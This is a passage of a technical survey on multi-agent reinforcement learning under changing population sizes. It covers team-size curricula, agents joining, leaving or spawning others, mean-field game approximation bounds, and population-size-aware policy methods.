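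Data can also become unbalanced within a team. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), dead players do nothing until everyone has died. The designers worried that players who lived longer would get more practice and pull further ahead, but they did not see this in 100 million steps of training.

In earlier work by Lamenza and colleagues, drone policies transferred better from small teams to large ones than the reverse. Policies trained with many drones did poorly with fewer, while those trained with few drones still worked in larger teams but took longer than they should have. A drone trained in a large team may never have had to cover the whole area, whereas one trained in a small team has already learned to do so and only has to avoid duplicating work.

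### Growing the team in stages

A *curriculum* orders training tasks, usually from easy to hard, and the number of agents can serve as the measure of difficulty. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) trains a small team, doubles it by copying every agent, and then trains it again. Because the best agents in a small team may adapt badly to a larger one, the method keeps several teams in parallel. Three teams of one kind of agent can be paired in six ways, counting a team paired with its own copy. The method trains all six combined teams at the new size and keeps the best three.

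In one game, sheep eat grass while wolves hunt them. Training started with 3 sheep and 2 wolves, and the numbers grew to 6 and 4, then 12 and 8, then 24 and 16. The first stage had 100,000 episodes and each later stage had 50,000. At the largest size, sheep trained with this curriculum earned ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without one.

That comparison is biased towards the curriculum, because all the sheep faced the curriculum's wolves, and only the curriculum's sheep had trained with wolves from the same process. The curriculum was also clearly ahead in a cooperative task where teams grew from 3 to 24 agents, which is cleaner evidence because the task had no opponents.

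Long and colleagues tested copies of the trained agents in a population twice as large as any used in training. Agents trained with the curriculum did far better than agents from the other two methods tested. The scores are normalised, so they rank the methods but do not measure how much performance the policies lost when the population doubled.

Starting with few agents does not suit every task. *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (Zhao, Li and Pajarinen, 2022) compares two tasks with opposite needs. In the first, ten players each choose one of ten actions and win only if all their choices differ. Random play wins about 0.04% of rounds (10!/10<sup>10</sup>), compared with half of rounds for two players with two actions. Training directly with ten players failed, but starting with few players and steadily adding more eventually worked.

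In the second task, eight agents have to cover eight landmarks and get no reward until they cover at least four. Training with eight agents failed, and so did starting with fewer and adding more. Drawing the number of agents at random worked well because the draws averaged about 11, and more agents make an early success more likely.

Zhao and colleagues' method chooses the sizes automatically. It shifts training towards team sizes where the critic's errors are largest, because large errors are a sign that there is still something to learn. Once the expected return passes a threshold, it shifts training towards the target size. A curriculum that favoured high returns could get stuck at a huge team size, where agents moving at random cover every landmark and have nothing left to learn. On both of these tasks and a StarCraft task, the method learned faster than a version guided by returns.

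Both studies vary N mainly to make training at one final size easier. Zhao and colleagues tested their policies only at the target size, so their results do not establish that the final policy would still work at the other sizes used in training.

### Adding an agent without retraining the team

When an agent joins during training, the system can avoid starting again if the newcomer has little to learn. In the design by Tang, Xu and Wang (2022), in *Transferable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Participating Agents*, all agents share attention layers and K small networks, or blocks, that propose probabilities for each action. Agent i mixes these proposals with its own weights β<sub>i</sub>, which add up to 1:

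π<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> β<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> π̂<sub>k</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>).

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the output of the attention layers for agent i. The critics have the same structure. When an agent joins, the algorithm freezes the shared networks and trains only the new agent's mixing weights and its own learned identity label. With two blocks, the new agent has four mixing weights, two for the policy and two for the critic. Regular training of all agents then resumes.

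In the main test, agents of two colours had to reach homes of their own colour without colliding. Tang and colleagues trained two agents of each colour for 150,000 episodes, then enlarged the team to three or four of each. The newcomers reached a high reward within about 1,000 episodes, whereas training a new team from scratch took more than 100,000. This comparison excludes the first 150,000 episodes, so the benefit is greatest when a team already exists or when membership changes often.

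When an agent leaves, the method ignores it. After one red agent left, the remaining team earned a high reward immediately, while a new team needed 70,000 episodes to reach the same reward.

This task favours the method because newcomers barely change what the other agents should do, which is still to go home and avoid collisions. Fine-tuning the whole network after the newcomers had learned did not significantly improve the reward.

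Adding an agent is harder in the one-bit game, which a team wins if exactly one agent picks 1. If three agents each pick 1 with probability 1/3, the best newcomer always picks 0, which keeps the team's chance of winning at 4/9. If every shared block has learned the probability 1/3, any mixture of blocks also gives 1/3, and the chance falls to 32/81. Only the newcomer's label could then make it behave differently. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a newcomer must be sufficiently similar to some existing agents.

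### Agents that create other agents

*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Precup and Perkins, 2026) gives every agent an additional action, "spawn", which adds another agent. Its model, the *partially observable fluid stochastic game*, includes a list of the N agents that could ever be present and a function L(s) that returns the agents alive in state s. Only living agents act. Spawning adds an agent if fewer than N are alive and otherwise has no effect.

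The solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. To prove that every such game has one, Sharma and colleagues treat unborn agents as players whose only action is to do nothing, similar to how absorbing states are used for agents that have died. The set of players is then fixed, so a 1964 theorem by Fink applies.

They also prove that some games have a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the policies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game. This excludes threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out, such as filling the grid with new agents. The proof requires that the game has a last step, everyone observes the joint actions, and agents remember their own past. Neither proof establishes whether a learning algorithm will find the equilibrium.

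Whether agents create new agents depends on how the designers divide the rewards. In the predator-prey game, capturing a prey takes two predators. Suppose each capture earns a reward of 5, split equally among all the predators, and creating a predator carries a penalty of 10, split equally among the existing ones. If two predators would catch 8 prey and three would catch 14, creating a third raises the team's total reward from 40 to 70 − 10 = 60. But each original predator's reward falls from 20 to 70/3 − 5 ≈ 18.3, so an algorithm that maximises each agent's own return will not create the third.

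In the experiments, teams started with two predators and could grow to ten, on a grid with 42 prey. With shared rewards, VDN, which maximises the sum of the agents' returns, settled at about six predators, while agents trained to maximise their own returns had little incentive to create more. When every predator received the full 5 for each capture and creating a predator carried a penalty of 50, creating the maximum number was best for each agent as well as for the team. VDN and MAPPO found this solution, but PPO and independent Q-learning, which train each agent separately, did not.

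Another experiment compared teams that could grow with fixed teams of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 predators. It used 20, 40, 60 or 80 prey and applied equivalent spawning costs to the fixed teams. Small fixed teams did well when there were few prey, and large ones did well when there were many. The growing team was competitive with the best fixed team at each number of prey, and it created more predators when there were more prey. Comparing it with teams trained at several sizes gives stronger evidence than comparing it with a single fixed team.

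Agents can also learn which kind of agent to create. In a version of the foraging task, a new agent inherits its parent's skill level. The team starts with one agent of level 1 and one of level 2, and collecting the hardest item takes a combined level of 5. If the level-2 agent creates a new agent, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but if the level-1 agent does, the total is 4. PPO, MAPPO and VDN all learned to create exactly one agent of level 2.

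The third environment, PuddleBridge, has a gate that is open in some episodes and closed in others. One agent can reach the goal alone through the open gate. If the gate is closed, the only route crosses puddles, and an agent can move from one puddle to the next only by standing on another agent. With a separate policy for each agent, VDN learned to create a second agent only when the gate was closed.

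Sharma and colleagues randomised the starting number of agents and the upper limit in each training episode so that the agents would practise with different team sizes. The agents also received information about the population and, in the predator-prey game, the number of prey. The results therefore do not show whether agents could judge the right team size without this information, or whether they would spawn sensibly above the trained limit.

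Agents in these experiments could create others but not remove them, and Sharma and colleagues leave environments with both creation and death to future work. A team that has grown to six predators keeps receiving a small penalty per step for all six, even when few prey remain. If predators could leave to avoid that penalty, the problem of the locked room would return, because an agent would have to value a reduction in the penalty that came after it had left.

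*Economy of Minds* (2026) both creates and removes agents in a population of language-model agents. Agents gain wealth by contributing to successful runs and lose it through unhelpful actions or long inactivity. Between episodes, the system deletes agents with negative wealth and adds new ones, including variants of wealthy agents, up to a maximum. Agents do not choose to leave, and the changes happen between episodes, so the system does not have to assign credit to an agent that leaves partway through a task.

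Assigning credit is harder when one language-model agent, the *orchestrator*, directs the others and can create them during a task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues that judging the orchestrator requires estimating how an alternative run would have gone, which cannot be done from recorded runs alone. In Sharma and colleagues' small games, the algorithms could learn from many episodes with different team sizes, but long tasks for language-model agents usually allow far fewer repetitions.

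## Mean-field games and how far they apply to finite populations

When hundreds or thousands of interchangeable agents share an environment, a model can track the fraction of agents in each state instead of each individual. Mean-field games do this in the limit of infinitely many agents. The population size N does not appear in such a game, so the policy that solves it does not depend on N. Whether that policy is robust to changes in the number of agents depends on how well the limit describes a finite population.

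### From N agents to a distribution

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a game among N identical, anonymous agents. Identical agents have the same possible states and actions and the same reward function. Anonymity means that an agent's reward may depend on how many others do something, but not on which ones. Let μ̂(s) be the fraction of agents in state s. An agent in state s that takes action a receives the reward R(s, a, μ̂) and moves to a new state with probabilities P(· | s, a, μ̂). Its policy's only inputs are its own state and sometimes the time.

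A typical mean-field game models a crowd in which each person walks to a destination with as little effort as possible, and dense areas are harder to cross. With 250 people on 100 cells, the crowd has 100<sup>250</sup> joint states, but its distribution over the cells is only 100 numbers.

As N grows, chance differences between agents average out, so the distribution becomes predictable. One agent's effect on it, at most 1/N, becomes negligible. In the limit, a *representative agent* therefore faces an ordinary one-agent problem in which the distribution μ, called the mean field, is given. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, developed this theory in the 2000s.

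An equilibrium is a policy π\* together with a distribution μ\* that satisfy two conditions. In the form that Benjamin and Abate use in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, for games whose distribution stays constant over time, they are

- optimality: V(π\*, μ\*) = max<sub>π</sub> V(π, μ\*), where V is the return of one agent against the population;
- stability: μ\*(s) = Σ<sub>s′,a′</sub> μ\*(s′) π\*(a′ | s′) P(s | s′, a′, μ\*).

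The policy π\* must be the best response to the distribution μ\*, and μ\* must be the distribution that results when everyone follows π\*. If the distribution changes over time, μ\* is a sequence of distributions, and π\* must produce that sequence from the starting distribution.

In a one-step example with invented numbers, drivers choose between a bridge and a longer road. The road always gives a reward of 1. If a share x of the drivers takes the bridge, the bridge gives 1.2 − x, minus a queueing penalty of 4(x − 0.2) when x is above 0.2. At x = 0.2 both routes give 1, so no driver can gain by switching. The equilibrium policy is to take the bridge with probability 0.2.

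An algorithm can look for such a policy by alternately finding the best response to the current distribution and computing the distribution that this response produces. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the computation needed for each step does not grow with the number of agents, because there is only one policy to train. But the alternation may not converge. If nobody takes the bridge, the best response is to take it, and once everybody does, the best response is to avoid it. Practical algorithms therefore tend to change the policy gradually.

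### Sampling noise and the finite-population bound

In a finite population, the share of agents in a place differs randomly from the predicted share. If each of N agents is there independently with probability p, the share has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). For a place that holds 20% of the agents on average, this is 0.057 with 50 agents and 0.025 with 250, a reduction by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, for five times as many agents.

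This noise determines how well the equilibrium policy works in the finite game. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove a bound for games with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that R and P are *Lipschitz* in the distribution, meaning that a small change in μ changes rewards and transition probabilities by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Let δ be the exploitability of a policy in the mean-field game, which is zero at an exact equilibrium. If all N agents follow the policy, no agent can gain more by deviating than

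2δ + C<sub>1</sub>/√N + C<sub>2</sub>/N.

The constants depend on the number of states, the horizon H and the sensitivity of R and P, but not on N. The equilibrium policy is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game, with an error of order 1/√N.

The proof first bounds the expected distance between the actual distribution and the mean field at each step. Because rewards vary smoothly with the distribution, an agent's return in the N-agent game is then close to its return in the mean-field game, even if that agent alone deviates. Since deviating brings no gain in the mean-field game, it can bring only a small gain in the N-agent game.

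At the bridge, a driver's best deviation is always to take the longer road. The table shows how much the driver gains by doing so when everyone else takes the bridge with probability 0.2.

| Drivers | Standard deviation of the bridge's share | Gain from deviating | Gain without the queueing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.0032 |
| 250 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0006 |
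| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.0045 | 0.0002 |

Queues lower the bridge's reward when too many drivers happen to choose it, and there is no matching bonus when too few do, so random variation in the number of drivers lowers the average reward. The gain falls by a factor of 2.2 as the number of drivers rises from 250 to 1,000, close to the factor of 2 that 1/√N implies. Without the queueing penalty, the effects of too many and too few drivers cancel out, and the gain falls as 1/N. The gain can therefore fall much faster in some games than the bound requires.

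Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, trace the 1/√N rate to Huang, Malhamé and Caines. *Linear-quadratic mean field games with Volterra dynamics* (2026) extends it to a class of games in which the past keeps influencing how states change. The rate can be slower. Yardim and colleagues cite a 2013 bound by Carmona and Delarue of order N<sup>−1/(d+4)</sup>, where d is the number of dimensions of a continuous state. With d = 1, halving that bound takes 32 times as many agents, compared with four times as many at the 1/√N rate.

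Most such results limit only the average gain, so a few agents can still gain a lot. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) makes this distinction for averages over players, where an average gain of 0.01 among 100 agents is compatible with one agent gaining 1. Djete and Touzi consider averages over random starting conditions. Under a strong smoothness condition, they prove a bound that holds for every player and every starting state. Under the usual, weaker condition, their bound excludes players with extreme starting states, and the excluded states become more extreme as the population grows.

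*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) reports experiments that agree with the theory. Agents learned independently in four one-step games, in populations of 20, 100 and 1,000. By the end of training, the most that any agent could still gain by deviating was smaller in the larger populations. The size of each population stayed fixed, so the experiments did not test the effect of changing it.

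### What the bound implies for a change from N to M agents

The equilibrium policy can run with any number of agents, and the bound applies at every population size. If the number changes from N to M, the bound on the gain from deviating changes from about C<sub>1</sub>/√N to about C<sub>1</sub>/√M without retraining, so the guarantee is tighter for larger populations. At the bridge, the same policy leaves a possible gain from deviating of 0.010 when 50 drivers become 250, and of 0.091 when 50 become 10.

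The proof also bounds how much the return changes with the number of agents. When every agent follows the policy, the return with N agents is within order 1/√N of the mean-field return, and the return with M agents is within order 1/√M of it, so the two returns are close when N and M are both large.

A policy can leave each agent little to gain from deviating alone and still not be good for the group. At the bridge's equilibrium everyone earns 1, but the average would be 1.01 if only 10% of drivers took the bridge. A cooperative team would look for that policy, and finding it is called mean-field control. The bound therefore does not limit the transfer gap for teams with a shared reward.

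The bound also requires rewards and transitions to depend on shares of the population, not on numbers of agents. Suppose the bridge has room for 10 cars before a queue forms, however many drivers there are. That is 20% of 50 drivers, but with 250 drivers the old policy still sends 20% of them, or 50 cars. The bound no longer applies because the game has changed. Policies that take N as an input address this case. Li and colleagues warn that an equilibrium policy for one N can do arbitrarily badly at another. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees little for small populations and nothing when the game depends on the number of agents.

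The one-bit game is outside the theorem for a related reason. In a team of M agents, the reward is 1 when the share of agents choosing 1 is 1/M, and 0 when it is 0 or 2/M. The reward peak narrows as M grows, so no fixed Lipschitz constant covers all team sizes. One agent's choice can change the reward between 0 and 1 at any team size, whereas the mean-field limit treats each agent's influence as negligible.

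Finally, the bound assumes that all agents except the deviator follow the same policy. When policies differ, Yardim and colleagues' estimate of how far the population strays from the mean field includes an extra term proportional to the average difference between the agents' policies and the reference policy, and adding agents does not reduce this term. Suppose 50 drivers who always take the bridge join 250 who follow the equilibrium policy. About a third of the drivers then take the bridge, its reward falls to 0.33, and one of the 250 could gain 0.13 by always taking the road. The numbers are almost the same if 500 such drivers join 2,500.

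The usual definition of exploitability assumes that all agents share one policy. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) adapts it to agents with different policies by freezing the policies of all agents but one and measuring how much that agent gains from further training. The result depends on how long the agent trains. The measure is also less informative in coordination games, where an agent gains little by deviating from the others even if their behaviour is poor.

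### Errors that grow with the length of the game

The main objection to the bound is that its constants can be very large. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two population distributions. Yardim and colleagues' constants grow roughly as H<sup>2</sup> if L is below 1, as H<sup>3</sup> if L equals 1, and as H<sup>2</sup>L<sup>H</sup> if L is above 1. With L = 1.5 and H = 20 steps, L<sup>H</sup> is about 3,300. Since the error falls as 1/√N, offsetting that factor would take about 11 million times as many agents.

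An upper bound may be loose, so Yardim and colleagues also constructed a game in which such growth is unavoidable. It has six states and two actions, and the agents start evenly split between a left and a right side. In each two-step round, every agent moves to a side with a probability that depends only on how many agents were on each side. An exactly even split stays even, but the rule magnifies any imbalance.

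Suppose each round magnifies the imbalance fivefold. With 10,000 agents, the initial imbalance is typically about 0.5 percentage points. It grows to 2.5 and then 12.5, and in the third round all the agents end up on one side. With a million agents, the imbalance typically starts at 0.05 points and they all end up on one side in the fifth round, so having a hundred times as many agents delays the collapse by only two rounds. Once all the agents are on one side, one action gives a higher reward than the other, but the mean-field policy still chooses between them evenly and loses reward in every later round. Yardim and colleagues prove that unless N is at least of order 2<sup>H</sup>, the gain from deviating grows in proportion to H.

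They find a similar problem in games without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ sets the effective horizon. In the worst case, the error shrinks no faster than N<sup>−log<sub>2</sub>(1/γ)</sup>. At γ = 0.9, halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents, and at γ = 0.99 it takes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> times as many.

The example depends on transitions that magnify imbalances. Many finite-horizon models assume that the population affects rewards but not transitions, so chance differences do not grow from step to step, and the constants grow only polynomially with H. For games without a fixed end, Yardim and colleagues recover the 1/√N rate if the transitions never magnify differences between distributions.

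Whether a real system meets these conditions depends on its details. In the crowd example of Laurière and colleagues, density can either make walking more tiring, which affects only rewards, or slow people down, which changes how they move. In the second case, the modeller would have to check whether the slowing magnifies imbalances.

Even in the constructed game, the finite population has a good policy. Yardim and colleagues' proof suggests that a different policy, constant over time, has an average exploitability per step that shrinks as the game gets longer. The mean-field calculation does not find this policy because, in the infinite-population limit, the population never leaves the even split.

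They also prove that finding a mean-field equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary many-player game, even with only two steps and transitions that do not depend on the population. This makes the policy harder to compute, but it does not affect how well the policy transfers to a different number of agents.

### When there are several equilibria

A mean-field game can have several equilibria, and some of them may predict a finite population's behaviour poorly. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, analysed a "follow the crowd" game with two states. A player's running cost is the fraction of other players in the opposite state. Switching faster costs more, and players also switch involuntarily at a background rate η.

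Starting from an even split, the game has one equilibrium if η is at least 1/2, because frequent involuntary switches make gathering in one state pointless. At a lower η, further equilibria appear once the game is long enough. With η = 0.25, their formulas give more than one equilibrium for games longer than about 2.4 time units, and seven at a length of 10. The population stays evenly split in one of these equilibria, and in others it gathers in one state or swings between the two.

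With finitely many players, each able to observe how many others are in each state, the game has only one Nash equilibrium. Hajek and Livesay prove that, for η above 0, any trajectory these equilibria converge to as the number of players grows is a mean-field equilibrium. They conjecture that only stable mean-field equilibria can be such limits, and give evidence for this. An equilibrium is stable here if best responses restore it after a small change in the expected crowd behaviour.

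The even split is still an approximate equilibrium for a large finite population. If everyone else ignores a small random imbalance, it stays small, and one player gains little by reacting to it. But if all players can observe the imbalance and respond, they may all move to the fuller state. The approximation result is therefore correct, but it does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

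Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, study games whose equilibria can be derived from a single optimisation problem. They show that, as N grows, the average state of the N players can converge only to solutions with the lowest cost in that problem, which rules out the other equilibria as limits. For almost every starting average, there is only one such solution. In their symmetric examples with several, the limit is random and each solution is equally likely.

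The problem disappears if the game has only one equilibrium. Cecchin and Dianetti note that this holds for short enough games, and under *monotonicity* conditions, which roughly mean that players prefer to spread out. The bridge game meets these conditions, since crowding makes the bridge less attractive. In a case study on when players choose to stop, *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (2018) found that a unique mean-field equilibrium was the limit of every sequence of finite-player equilibria. When there were several mean-field equilibria, only some were limits. Convergence also needs some regularity. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives an example with a cost that grows without bound, in which finite-player equilibria converge to a distribution that is not a mean-field equilibrium.

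Having more than one equilibrium also matters when a population grows. If residents learned to gather in one state and newcomers, trained separately, learned to gather in the other, each policy would be an equilibrium on its own, but the mixture would not. The bound for the larger population applies only if the newcomers adopt the residents' policy.

### Learning a smaller description of the population

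Even the distribution can be too large to work with. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, September 2026) uses a routing game in which each agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations, passing through one of four nodes in each of two layers. The distribution over journeys and routes has 400 entries (25 journeys with 16 routes each), but travel times depend only on the traffic on the network's 56 links.

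Their method learns such a summary from data without being told what the links are. A network f turns each sampled agent's state and action into a vector, and the summary is the average of these vectors over K sampled agents:

m̂ = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> f(x<sub>k</sub>, a<sub>k</sub>).

A second network predicts an agent's reward from m̂ and the agent's own state and action. In games with several steps, another component predicts the next state in the same way. The averaging is the mean pooling described earlier, so the sample can have any size.

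The data are E recorded episodes, each with one agent's trajectory and, for every step, K agents sampled from the population. The planning method keeps all models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the smallest estimated gain from deviating, judging deviations by the most favourable of these models and the policy itself by the least favourable. With high probability, the policy's exploitability is at most of order

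√κ · (√(H<sup>3</sup> log|Θ| / E) + √(H<sup>3</sup> / K)),

plus the error of the optimisation. Here |Θ| is the number of candidate models, and κ measures how poorly the recorded data cover an equilibrium policy and the deviations from it. The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the summary. The second term is sampling noise again. Recording more episodes does not remove it, because each episode still gives only a rough estimate of the population at that moment.

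The full algorithm takes too much computation to run, so the experiments tested only the learned summary, in the one-step routing game. They used 1,000 to 200,000 recorded observations and samples of 1 to 1,024 agents. With the most data, the learned summary gave better reward predictions and policies closer to equilibrium than a model without population data. It also did better than a model that averaged the agents' raw features before processing them. That average includes how many agents start at each origin and how many use each middle link, but not how many go from a given origin to a given first node. Models that received the true link traffic did best.

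A model that received the full 400-entry distribution also did worse on average than the model that used the learned summary, although the two had almost the same number of weights. In principle the full distribution contains everything the model needs, and Makkar and colleagues note that another architecture or more training could change the result.

K is the number of sampled agents, not the size of the population. The simulator calculated every reward from the exact distribution, as if the population were infinite, so a larger K only made the summary more accurate. The experiments therefore show how many agents a learner needs to sample, but they don't test whether its policy still works when the population grows or shrinks.

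## Population size and total mass as variables in mean-field games

A mean field gives the fraction of agents in each state, so 100 agents and 10,000 agents spread in the same way have the same mean field. Whether the missing population size matters depends on the reward.

Suppose people in a square divided into ten cells dislike crowds, and each person's reward is 1 minus the share of the crowd in their cell. If the crowd spreads evenly, everyone earns 0.9, whether there are 100 people or 10,000. An even spread is an equilibrium for both crowds, and a policy that produces it does not need the number of people as an input.

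Now suppose the penalty is 0.01 for each person in the cell, and moving to another cell adds a penalty of 0.1. One cell holds 12% of the crowd and the next holds 8%. With 100 people, someone who moves goes from a cell of 12 to a cell of 9, which reduces their crowding penalty by 0.03, less than the penalty for moving. With 10,000 people, the same move reduces it by 3.99, so moving is worthwhile. The mean field is the same in both cases, but the best action is different.

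The one-bit game, which a team wins if exactly one agent picks 1, is an extreme case of dependence on the number of agents. The share of agents who pick 1 in a winning team is 1% for 100 agents, 0.01% for 10,000 and zero in the limit. In the limit, a team with a single 1 therefore has the same mean field as a team with none, although the first wins and the second loses. If all agents pick 1 with the same probability, the best probability for M agents is 1/M, which also tends to zero. Agents who use the limiting probability of zero never win, while agents who know M and use 1/M win at least 1/e (about 36.8%) of their games at any team size.

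The error bound for mean-field policies assumes that small changes in the distribution have small effects. Jeloka and colleagues call such regularity assumptions standard and say they ensure that identical shared policies scale well with population size. The one-bit game does not satisfy these assumptions, but the first crowd game does, because one person's move changes the reward by no more than it changes the shares.

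### When nobody knows the number of players

The classical treatment of an unknown number of players is the *Poisson game*, which Roger Myerson introduced in the 1990s. The number of players follows a Poisson distribution with known mean n, and the players choose their actions without knowing how many others there are.

In a one-bit game of this kind, if every player picks 1 with probability p, the number of 1s is also Poisson, with mean np. The chance of winning is np e<sup>−np</sup>, which peaks at p = 1/n with the value 1/e. With ten players expected, a team using p = 0.1 wins 36.8% of games, compared with 38.7% for a team that knows it has exactly ten players.

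The choice p = 1/n is also a Nash equilibrium. A player who picks 1 wins if none of the others picks 1, and a player who picks 0 wins if exactly one of the others picks 1. Both events have probability 1/e, so no player gains by switching. The Poisson model works here because it keeps the expected number of 1s, np, which the mean-field limit discards. It still requires the players to know n, and the number of players does not change during the game.

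### Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization

Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), the method of Li and colleagues, gives the policy N directly. It applies to games among N identical agents whose rewards and transitions depend on the distribution of those agents over states. One set of trained networks produces a policy for every N from 2 to 200, in four steps:

1. PAPO writes N as a binary number with 12 digits, so 200 becomes 000011001000. A trained layer turns the digits into a vector.
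2. A hypernetwork takes this vector and generates the weights of a three-layer policy network, so each population size gets its own policy.
3. The generated policy takes an agent's state, the time and the vector for N, and outputs the probabilities of the actions.
4. In each training episode, PAPO draws N at random, with every size equally likely, and all N agents follow the generated policy for 20 steps. The PPO algorithm updates the networks every five episodes, using the experience of only one agent per episode.

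PAPO keeps only one agent's experience per episode, so an episode with 200 agents supplies no more data than one with two. Lamenza and colleagues needed unequal sampling in their drone training to correct the imbalance in data between population sizes.

The binary digits matter because training collapsed when the input was N itself, although agents in the taxi task still earned some positive reward. Li and colleagues explain that large values of N contribute more to the network's error and dominate its updates. They also examined untrained networks. With N as a plain number, the initial policy chose almost evenly among the actions for small populations but strongly favoured some actions for large ones, which leaves little exploration. With binary digits, it chose almost evenly at all population sizes.

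The experiments used three environments:

- In Exploration, agents on a 10 × 10 grid earn −log(share of agents in their cell), so they want to spread out.
- In Taxi Matching, the same quantity is multiplied by the value of the orders in the cell, and most orders are near the centre.
- In Crowd in Circle, agents on a ring of 20 cells earn the crowd reward plus 5 for being at a point of interest, which moves halfway through the episode.

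The comparison methods separate the effects of the two ways of using N from the effect of a larger network. The sizes in the table are for Exploration.

| Method | N as an input to the policy | N through a hypernetwork | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | 45,000 |
| AugPPO | Yes | No | 81,000 |
| PPO-Large | No | No | 10.2 million |
| AugPPO-Large | Yes | No | 10.5 million |
| HyperPPO | No | Yes | 10.2 million |
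| PAPO | Yes | Yes | 10.2 million |

Li and colleagues trained all methods on the same range of population sizes for 20 million episodes, with three random seeds. To test a policy, they trained one agent for a million more episodes against the others' fixed policies and measured how much it gained. This can underestimate exploitability, since a better-trained agent might gain more.

PAPO left the smallest gain across the tested sizes, from 10 to 200 in steps of 10. AugPPO and HyperPPO did about equally well, so neither way of using N was clearly better alone. Extra weights did not make up for the lack of PAPO's design, and AugPPO-Large sometimes did worse than PPO-Large even though it received N. In a smaller taxi test with 2 to 50 agents, PAPO did about as well at N = 20 as a policy trained only at that size for the same number of episodes. This is evidence that training across many sizes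 need not reduce performance at one of them.

When Li and colleagues tested populations of 220 to 400, outside the training range, however, the methods that received N gave erratic results, sometimes much worse than those of methods without it. The encoding may be part of the reason. No training size reached 256, so the binary digit for 256 was always 0 and the weights attached to it were never trained. That digit was 1 for eight of the ten new sizes. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training to improve generalisation.

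The policies that PAPO generated for N and N + 1 agents represented the same states more similarly as N grew, and their similarity fitted the curve 1 − a/N<sup>b</sup>. This is consistent with the policies approaching a mean-field limit but does not prove it, because many small differences between neighbouring sizes can add up to a large one.

A limit is plausible in these environments because their rewards depend only on shares of the population. The number of agents matters mainly when it is small. In Exploration, one of two agents makes up half the distribution and can earn at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, while one of 200 makes up 0.5% and can earn up to 5.3. The experiments did not include rewards that depend on a count, such as a reward for crossing a bridge with room for ten cars, where the best policy keeps changing as N grows.

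### Total mass

PAPO keeps N constant within an episode. In other models, the population size changes during the game. These models use a distribution that gives the number of agents in each state divided by the number at the start. Its sum over all states is the *total mass*, which need not equal 1. The table shows examples of crowds in two rooms.

| Event | Agents in each room afterwards | Shares of those present | Numbers divided by the starting number |
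|---|---|---|---|
| 500 agents start, evenly split | 250, 250 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Half of each room then leaves | 125, 125 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Instead, 500 newcomers join, evenly split | 500, 500 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 5,000 agents start and 5,000 join, evenly split | 5,000, 5,000 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The last column, total mass, shows whether the population grew or shrank, which the shares do not. It is measured relative to the starting population, so it is the same when 500 agents become 1,000 as when 5,000 become 10,000.

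A modeller can avoid this by always dividing the number of agents by the same reference number. Suppose a bridge has room for ten cars before a queue forms, and a mass of 1 stands for 50 drivers. If the bridge's reward depends on the number of cars as it did in the earlier example with 50 drivers, ten cars take the bridge at equilibrium. Each driver in a population of mass M should then take the bridge with probability 0.2/M, which is 0.2 for 50 drivers and 0.04 for 250.

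The policy now adjusts to the number of drivers, but the sampling noise does not shrink. The number of cars on the bridge has a standard deviation of 2.8 with 50 drivers and 3.1 with 250. Extra drivers make the flow more predictable only if the bridge's capacity grows with them, as the usual mean-field approximation assumes.

### Players who drop out

In *N-player games and mean field games with absorption* (Campi and Fischer, 2016), players move continuously under their own control and random noise, and a player who leaves a given region is permanently removed from the game. The region's edge, called an *absorbing boundary*, could represent the point at which a bank defaults.

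Campi and Fischer recompute the distribution over the surviving players at every moment, so it adds up to 1 even as players drop out. As the number of players goes to infinity, it becomes the probability distribution of a player's state given that the player has not yet dropped out. Suppose a market starts with 600 strong and 400 weak banks, and 200 of the weak ones fail. The survivors then respond to a mix of 75% strong and 25% weak banks, just as they would if the market had started with 800 banks in those proportions. Total mass falls, but the survivors' costs and movements do not depend on it.

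Players anticipate their own exit, because each player's costs run only until that player drops out or the game ends. A player near the boundary can exert extra effort, at a higher cost, to stay away from it. Players also plan for the changing mix of survivors.

Campi and Fischer study mean-field games in which players are absorbed at a boundary. They prove that a sufficiently regular mean-field solution gives an approximate Nash equilibrium when there are many players, provided that noise affects every direction of movement. They also construct a noise-free game in which the mean-field policy is not even close to optimal for finitely many players. Costs jump at the boundary, and a player's ability to steer can differ between the limit and the finite game. Without absorption, the approximation is known to hold even without noise.

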